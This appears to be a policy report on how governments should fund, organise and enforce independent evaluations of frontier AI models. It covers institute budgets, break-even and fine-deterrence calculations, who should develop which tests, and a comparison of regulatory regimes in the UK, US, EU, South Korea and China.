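| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Setting up the institute |

The leading developers' capital spending in 2025 ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion per company, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). The British institute's £60 million, or about $80 million, is 0.08 per cent of the upper figure, and CAISI's $15 million is 0.015 per cent. Governments don't need to match these sums, because most of the companies' money buys data centres, and testing a product should cost much less than making it. But the gap makes it hard for governments to compete for staff and computing power.

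The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs up to $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. That includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field. A minimal version would cost $26 million. Each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so CAISI's $10 million appropriation would pay for about 28 of them and leave nothing for computing.

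The think tank also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of government spending. That looks too high. British public spending is roughly £1.35 trillion and American federal spending about $7 trillion, so an equal share would be nearer $300 million, which is still about 20 times what CAISI has.

### Four arguments for public money

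Evaluation methods are a public good, because anyone can use a published method, including competitors of the company that paid for it. Suppose a new method costs $5 million to develop and would save each of ten developers $1 million. It is worth $10 million in total, but no single developer would gain by paying for it alone. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, expects some kinds of AI research to stay underfunded if only commercial incentives guide them. Watney (2023) described a related problem to Congress in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* Companies publicise the benchmarks that make their own models look best, so the public lacks a common measure.

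Companies pay for some shared work, such as the biology trial that the Frontier Model Forum helped fund. The argument that evaluation is a public good applies much better to developing a method than to using it. When an evaluator runs an established test on a company's new model, the company benefits from being able to sell the model and can treat the test as a normal development cost. Governments, like companies, are tempted to let others pay. If Britain publishes a good method, Canada can use it for free, which is a reason for countries to share costs as well as results.

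A company that tests its own model has a conflict of interest because it gains from a reassuring result. The remedy is to take the choice of evaluator, and control over what the evaluator publishes, away from the company. Public funding is one way to do this. Companies could equally pay into a central pool that funds evaluators, like the one that paid auditors in the Gujarat experiment.

Governments also have interests of their own, so public funding does not make an evaluator independent if the government can keep an unwelcome result secret. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites two former officials who said CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute its findings to please the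 technology industry.

Some tests require classified knowledge, for example about pathogens that people have already engineered. This is a good reason for government experts to do the testing, but the government could still charge the developer for it. Such tests may also be a small part of the total. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, warns against overestimating how much work needs a security clearance. Many tests of biological risk only check whether a model gives useful guidance on laboratory methods.

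The most convincing argument for public funding is that a legal duty means little if the state cannot check whether companies meet it. The European Commission can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of euros, but the safety unit that has to find the evidence has only about 40 people. Even if private firms do most of the testing, officials need enough expertise to recognise a bad test. They do not have to repeat every test, just as a tax authority does not audit every return. Checking a random sample would give companies a reason to be careful with every test.

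### How much good would the spending have to do?

Nobody knows how likely an AI disaster is, which makes an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits very difficult. A break-even analysis instead calculates how much good the spending would have to do to cover its cost. RAND, an American research organisation, takes this approach in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), RAND examines whether such an investment could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

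In its simplest form, the spending pays for itself if

Δp × L > C

Here Δp is the fall in the probability of a disaster, L is the loss the disaster would cause, and C is the cost of the programme. A $10 billion programme that might prevent a $10 trillion loss breaks even if it lowers the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. For comparison, the International Monetary Fund estimated in early 2022 that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion by 2024.

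The required fall depends heavily on the size of the loss. The last column below uses the cost of a smaller proposal, in which the New Lines Institute (2026) calls for $1.5 billion of federally coordinated investment over five years in AI for safety-critical uses.

| Loss avoided | Fall needed at a cost of $10 billion | Fall needed at a cost of $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
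| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point | 0.15 percentage points |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points | 0.015 percentage points |
| $100 trillion | 0.01 percentage points | 0.0015 percentage points |

Several other assumptions can make the $10 billion programme harder to justify. Research often fails, so suppose it has only a one-in-five chance of producing anything useful. Suppose also that the disaster would come in ten years, and that economists discount future losses by 3 per cent a year. Finally, suppose companies would have done 40 per cent of the work anyway. The programme would then have to lower the probability by

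0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.744 × 0.6) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

if it succeeded, which is eleven times the original figure.

The initial risk also matters, because a programme cannot remove more risk than there is. If the chance of a $10 trillion disaster is 5 per cent, the programme breaks even by removing a fiftieth of that risk. If the chance is only 0.05 per cent, even removing all of it would save an expected $5 billion, half the programme's $10 billion cost. The best argument against a large programme is therefore that the initial risk is very small.

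A government that counts only losses at home will also want to spend less. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. If it bore a quarter of a $10 trillion global loss, the programme would have to reduce the risk by 0.4 percentage points, rather than 0.1, to justify its cost. But better research could bring benefits even without a disaster, for example by making AI reliable enough for hospitals to use, and the programme would then need to reduce the risk by less.

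For evaluation in particular, a test reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a developer builds a model that would cause a $10 trillion disaster. Testers have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the danger, someone with enough power acts on the warning 40 per cent of the time, and the action works half the time. The fall in probability is

1% × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 percentage points,

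which is just enough to justify $10 billion. If a law raised the chance of action from 40 to 80 per cent, the same tests would be worth twice as much. A power to stop a release could therefore add as much value as doubling the chance of detection, and probably at a much lower cost.

### Can anyone estimate the loss?

L is often the weakest number in these calculations. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests improving it by requiring insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as the US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers would probably do this best for events such as an attack on a power grid, for which they have some comparable losses. They would have much less evidence for pricing a loss of human control over AI.

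A range of estimates is still useful. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also published by RAND, uses four intermediate scenarios to explore how different costs of AI risk would affect the net benefits of AI for a country and the world. A government could test its safety budget against a similar set of scenarios to see which programmes remain worthwhile in most of them.

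In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) bases his estimates on what people would pay to stay alive, rather than on the cost of a particular disaster. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million when assessing safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over 20 years, that amount could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP annually, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

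For the United States, 1 per cent of GDP is about $300 billion a year, or 20,000 times CAISI's current resources. Jones's figure covers every way of reducing the risk, of which evaluation is only one. There are also far too few trained researchers to spend that much well next year. His result is stronger evidence that current budgets are too low than that they should be any particular size.

Break-even analysis is similarly limited, because almost any programme passes if L is large enough, including a badly designed one. So a government also has to compare the programme with other ways of spending the same money on the same danger, such as better defences against cyberattacks or pandemics. The case for spending the first few tens of millions of dollars on evaluation seems strong on almost any assumptions that take the risk seriously, because officials would otherwise know very little about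 the models they are supposed to govern.

### Budgets, grants and contracts

An institute with its own budget can keep secrets, build expertise and decide what to test without asking a client. It can also respond quickly, as Britain's did when it built harder cyber ranges in 2026. But public bodies struggle to match the companies' salaries, and one institute can become what Thurnherr and colleagues call a "single point of failure" if its funding or leadership changes.

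Research grants spread the work more widely. In 2024 Britain announced £8.5 million for its Systemic Safety Grants, which fund research on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and failures in the financial system. It later launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on AI security, with grants of up to £200,000 per project. Grants let researchers try unusual methods and repeat each other's work, but officials have less control over the result.

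Grants can also be too small. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with great uncertainty, that even the lightest of its four levels of outside audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. It puts the second level at $1 million or more and the two deepest at several million dollars a year. A grant of £200,000, or about $270,000, might pay for a new test but not for a thorough assessment of a company.

The Alignment Project, which the British institute leads, combines public and private money for research on keeping AI systems under human control. It started in July 2025 with £15 million, and later contributions, including from OpenAI and Microsoft, raised this to £27 million. Anthropic also backs it. A mixed fund can support more work than the institute could alone, but the companies should not choose the projects, particularly where a result could embarrass one of them.

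Under a contract, a government specifies what it wants and pays an outside group to deliver it. The European Commission's tender does this for several kinds of dangerous capability. Contractors bring expertise that officials lack, and officials can supervise them more closely than they can grant holders. Contracts work less well when nobody yet knows how to measure something, because it is hard to write a specification for an unsolved research problem.

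### Should developers pay instead?

Developers profit from their models and create the risk, so there is a case for having them, rather than taxpayers, pay for the tests. CNAS (2026) recommends shaping market incentives so that companies take the costs and benefits of AI safety and security into account. If the public pays for all testing, a company has less reason to avoid building a model that is expensive to test.

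Voluntary help from companies is the easiest to arrange. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million of model credits to a British biosecurity initiative, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Credits are useful to researchers who need to run models many times, but they cannot pay salaries, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value. In the United States, a bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. The foundation would help with expensive recruitment programmes but would be a poor way to pay for tests of the donors' own models.

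Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that selects and pays the assessors, so that no assessor depends on the company it is examining. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year. Four companies each spending $50 billion would together provide $100 million, more than the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies after a set period.

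One proposed model for a voluntary evaluation fund is Germany's TÜV inspection associations. After a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businesspeople founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The precedent is encouraging, but boiler owners had a strong interest in finding faults that could destroy their own factories, whereas an AI developer would suffer only part of the harm from a global disaster. A developer might also leave a voluntary fund after a damaging report, so contributions would be more secure if a law required them.

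A compulsory levy would need a better base than capital spending, because a developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending of its own. A levy on total computing spending would be harder to avoid. Jones has suggested funding safety research through a tax on specialised AI chips (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Governments could collect this tax from a small number of chip companies, but universities and hospitals that buy the chips would also pay it unless the law exempted them.

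Fees for testing are the most direct way to charge developers. The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug. If an AI regulator charged $1 million per covered model and tested 30 models a year, it would raise $30 million a year, slightly more than the White House requested for CAISI in 2027. Revenue from fees would rise with the number of releases, which would help prevent a queue for testing. Fees should be lower for small developers, and the regulator must keep the money whether a model passes or fails.

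It would be sensible for developers to pay fees for tests of their own models. Those fees would not cover the research needed to invent the tests, so a levy and general taxation would be a better way to fund it. Taxpayers alone should pay for the officials who check the results, so that their funding does not fall when companies release fewer models in a given year.

### Who should develop which test

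The Oxford Martin memo divides the decision into two steps. A government first identifies who has the expertise, secret information, access to models and money to develop a test. It then asks which of them would be quick and independent enough. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, the government also needs to know whether it could detect a bad test.

The memo works through three examples.

- **Detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons.** This test may need classified information and deep access to the model, so a public institute should develop it.
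- **Help with biological weapons from unclassified information.** Trials with novices need biological expertise but little special access. The government should fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.
- **Cyber misuse by people with ordinary access.** Plenty of experts work outside government, so the recommendation is the same.

The British institute tested models with their safeguards off, which requires much more trust from developers than testing with ordinary access. Its decision to build its own cyber ranges doesn't necessarily contradict the last recommendation, because the details of a test can matter more than the general type of risk.

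A sociotechnical evaluation of emotional reliance on chatbots needs psychologists and records of how people use the product, but no state secrets. A company that earns more when people spend longer with its chatbot has a clear conflict of interest in studying this. Giving universities grants and a legal right to usage data would work better than having the government or the developer run the study.

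### Ageing tests, politics and stronger models

Publicly funded tests can soon become useless. Models beat the British institute's hardest cyber range within months of its construction. This suggests that CAISI's tests would need major updates sooner than the Institute for Progress assumes. It expects that they could run for many years without them, freeing staff for other work. NIST keeps the data on its new platform private, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), but this does not make the questions harder. Governments should budget for replacing tests every year, and spend more on reusable software and skilled staff than on any single benchmark.

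Political priorities change, sometimes faster than the technology. CAISI has had three names since 2023. It hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. Some observers hope that closer ties to the White House will bring it more money, but funding that depends on one president's interest can disappear just as easily. Britain's plan, which runs to 2029–30, offers more protection, although a later government could change it. Spreading the money among an institute, universities and a pooled fund would keep some of the work going if one source ended.

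Public tests may help developers build stronger models. A good measure of hacking ability gives a company a target to train towards, and techniques for drawing out a model's full ability can also improve a commercial product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts and calls for more public and private money for research. That money could widen the gap if it mainly produced better training targets.

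How serious this is depends on what a test measures. Companies already have their own measures of coding and reasoning, so another public benchmark probably adds little to their progress. A detailed test of the steps in making a weapon could be much more harmful, and an institute should keep it secret. For qualities such as accuracy or resistance to misuse, a public test is useful because it gives companies a reason to train towards it. Watney recommended a public leaderboard for problems such as bias and inaccuracy, modelled on NIST's long-running tests of face recognition software, so that companies would compete to improve.

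## How the regimes compare

Six regimes for advanced AI were in operation in early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws will join California's on 1 January 2027.

| | Whom it covers | What they must do | Who checks | Who can stop a release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Developers that agree to testing | Nothing by law | AI Security Institute, with consent | Nobody | None |
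| United States (federal) | Developers that sign agreements or receive an export order | Give the agreed access; obey any export order | CAISI, with consent | Commerce Department, where export law applies | None under the agreements; export law has its own penalties |
| California | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and release reports; report incidents | Attorney general, without routine checks | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
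| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 operations or by designation | In the upper tier, evaluate and secure models, reduce risks and report incidents | AI Office | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | Systems above 10^26 operations that meet two further tests (none known in January 2026) | Assess and reduce risks; send the results to the minister | Science ministry | Science ministry, but only to end a breach | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
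| China | Public AI services that could influence opinion | Carry out a security assessment and register | The provider, then the internet regulator | Internet regulator | No fines of its own; suspension, or penalties under other laws |

These powers are set out in law, but in February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the new laws would affect companies' risk management or the harm their models do.

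### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments have to deal with models built by foreign companies. Schwab and colleagues studied how nineteen such countries and the EU do this. They searched official sources up to 30 July 2026 and found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that address general-purpose AI or its particular risks. From the full texts they extracted 382 provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk; evaluating models or verifying claims about them; prohibiting certain uses or capabilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. For each provision they recorded who bears the duty, how firm the wording is and whether it is part of binding law. They also recorded when a complete search of a country found nothing in one of the areas.

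Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 per cent) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had none of their own. Even a binding provision may have little to do with developers. Britain had twelve, all in two statutes on online safety and crime, but none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

Evaluation had the smallest share of binding provisions of the four areas, at six out of 136. Ninety of the 136 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves, and most of those that named a safety test did not specify what would count as failing it. No named safety or evaluation institute had enforcement powers. The European AI Office, which is a regulator as well as an evaluator, was the only evaluation body that could act on what it found.

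The study lists Article 30 of the Korean act among binding evaluation provisions and describes it as applying to the company that built the model, which casts doubt on the study's conclusion that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

The study also leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, as well as defence and national security. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the 22 per cent does not describe the whole world. They took some of their definitions from the EU's AI Act, which partly explains why the EU covers the four areas best. An AI model helped extract about 80 per cent of the records, though a researcher checked each one against the original text.

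The most important limit of this comparison is that legal form can be a poor guide to what companies do. Japan had no binding provisions, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey".

Qiao and colleagues found a similar imbalance by a different method, rating 24 countries on their readiness for frontier AI using public information up to the end of August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

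### Should one body both test and enforce?

The main reason to keep testers apart from enforcers is that it helps testers get access to models. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says developers trust the British institute enough to let it test models before release, and that no other independent body has achieved this level of access. A developer may discuss an alarming result freely with scientists but tell a regulator only what the law requires. Scientists who do not have to defend a fine in court can also be more candid about how uncertain a result is.

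The same paper warns, however, that close relations with companies create a risk of regulatory capture and reduce the appetite for tougher enforcement. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also said that an organisation that has provided services to a developer should not later audit it. An institute that helps a company improve a safeguard, as CAISI's agreements allow, could end up judging its own work. Governments can also get access without relying on trust, as when Anthropic promised the US government earlier access after the export controls of June.

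Those who would combine evaluation and regulation in one body worry that findings will otherwise not be acted on. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about AI in policing, calls for a body with both technical expertise and regulatory authority. Without enforcement, it argues, the body's conditions would become recommendations that police forces under pressure could avoid. One body also needs fewer experts than two, and experts are scarce even at the EU's AI Office. But the paper warns that nobody else might have the skill to check the combined body's evaluations.

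American regulation of medical devices suggests that the combination can work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices that use AI before they go on sale, and can later recall them or withdraw their authorisation. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong, though this is one analyst's judgement. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 such devices, 76 per cent of them in radiology. Most were narrow systems whose performance FDA reviewers could assess, and none used generative AI, so this record is weak evidence of how the FDA would cope with a frontier model.

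The United States uses both binding and advisory oversight in nuclear safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules for reactors and has inspectors on site with real-time monitoring data, as Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, can only make recommendations to the energy secretary, who must respond publicly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) prefers binding oversight for a government-led project to build highly capable AI. It proposes a board that could halt the development or deployment of a model, but only on questions of technical safety, so that the board did not gain too much power.

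A middle option is to require separate testers to report to the enforcer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes independent verifiers, with a committee to assign them and an independent fund to pay them. The body that licenses and oversees the verifiers would receive their full findings, and the public would get a short statement.

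This looks like the best design for frontier models, as long as developers cannot refuse access. If access stayed voluntary, a duty to pass on every finding could deter developers from granting it, just as a regulator might. A law could limit the duty to serious dangers defined in advance and require the regulator to respond to each report by a deadline. Britain would be well placed to try this if it adopted the Commons committee's proposal for a regulator separate from the institute.

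### When a fine deters

The table compares the maximum fines for a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion a year, treating a dollar as equal to a euro for simplicity.

| | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | $3 million for a later violation | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
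| California | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| South Korea | About $20,000 | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |

Fines may be much lower than the maximum. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, officials must take account of any commitments the company has made in a code of practice.

For a company that weighs only costs and benefits, a fine deters a breach if

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the breach, F is the fine and G is what the developer gains from it. Suppose the developer could earn an extra €30 million by skipping two weeks of tests and launching early. A fine of €600 million would deter it if the chance of punishment were above 5 per cent. With a fine of €120 million, like the one the Commission imposed on X, the chance would have to be above 25 per cent. California's $1 million fine would not be enough even if punishment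 were certain.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the damage to a company's reputation, L, so the condition becomes

p × (F + L) > G

The paper illustrates this with India's data protection law. Complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion rupees and the damage to its reputation costs another 1 billion. If the chance of a breach that the authorities detect and punish is 15 per cent, breaking the rules has an expected cost of 525 million rupees, over five times the cost of complying. Even at 3 per cent, breaking the rules would cost more than complying. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

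That conclusion fits the EU, where the maximum fine is already large. More inspectors, better protection for whistleblowers and complaints from companies that build on a model would all raise p. It fits California less well. If exposure would cost the developer €200 million in lost business, a 15 per cent chance of being caught would deter it there too, but almost all of the deterrence would come from bad publicity. Keeping incident reports confidential weakens this effect, because customers cannot react to incidents they don't hear about.

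Unlike a fine, an order to stop can take away the gain itself. If half of this developer's revenue depended on its newest model, a worldwide suspension would cost about €27 million a day and would exceed the maximum EU fine after 22 days. At that rate, the 18 days of American controls on Fable 5 would have cost the developer about €490 million. The loss would be smaller if customers switched to the company's older models, and larger if they left permanently for a rival. Assuming that Europe provides a quarter of the revenue, a withdrawal from the EU alone would take about 88 days to cost as much as the fine.

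Orders also have the advantage of timing, because an order can keep a dangerous model away from the public, whereas a fine usually comes long after the breach. But an order harms an innocent company just as much as a careless one, so access to a judge within days matters more for orders than for fines.

### Foreign developers

A government can regulate foreign developers mainly because they want customers in its country. The EU's duties apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. A company based elsewhere must normally appoint a representative in the EU before doing so, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. South Korea requires a local representative only from companies above certain sizes, and China can block a service that does not register. American export law instead restricts foreigners' access to American models.

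### Models used only inside a company

A company can use a model internally long before releasing it. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Kwon and Casper point out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's code and computers. Internal versions also change continuously, so a single assessment soon goes out of date. There are no customers or outside researchers to notice problems, so regulators may not know that a model exists.

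California goes further than most regimes by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The state receives only the summaries, not the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper also criticise the law for leaving key terms such as "extensively" undefined.

Pistillo explains that it is still unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. In the Commission's view, a company can put a model on the market by using it internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen European job applicants would probably meet this test. One that used it only to help design the next model might not, and could also rely on an exemption for AI whose sole purpose is scientific research and development.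 Kwon and Casper read that exemption narrowly, which would make it hard to claim for a model that also wrote code for the company's commercial products.

China's interim measures do not cover purely internal use, and neither Britain nor the US federal government has a general law that does. These omissions are serious because companies now use their models to build the next ones, and the most capable model at any time may be one the public cannot use.

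### Open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so any effective check has to come before publication. The EU requires providers in its upper tier to evaluate their models whether or not they publish the weights. California's release reports cover open models too, but officials cannot block publication because of a worrying report. China's registration applies to public services, so it may not cover a company that publishes only the weights.

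The EU's rules are much lighter for open models below its upper tier. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts their providers from most documentation duties if the licence is free and open and the weights, architecture and usage information are public. According to the Commission's FAQ, foreign providers of such models may also be exempt from appointing a representative in the EU. A model like DeepSeek-V3, which is below the compute threshold, could qualify if its licence met the conditions. Unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk, its developer would not have to evaluate it for dangerous capabilities, and officials might have nobody in Europe to contact.
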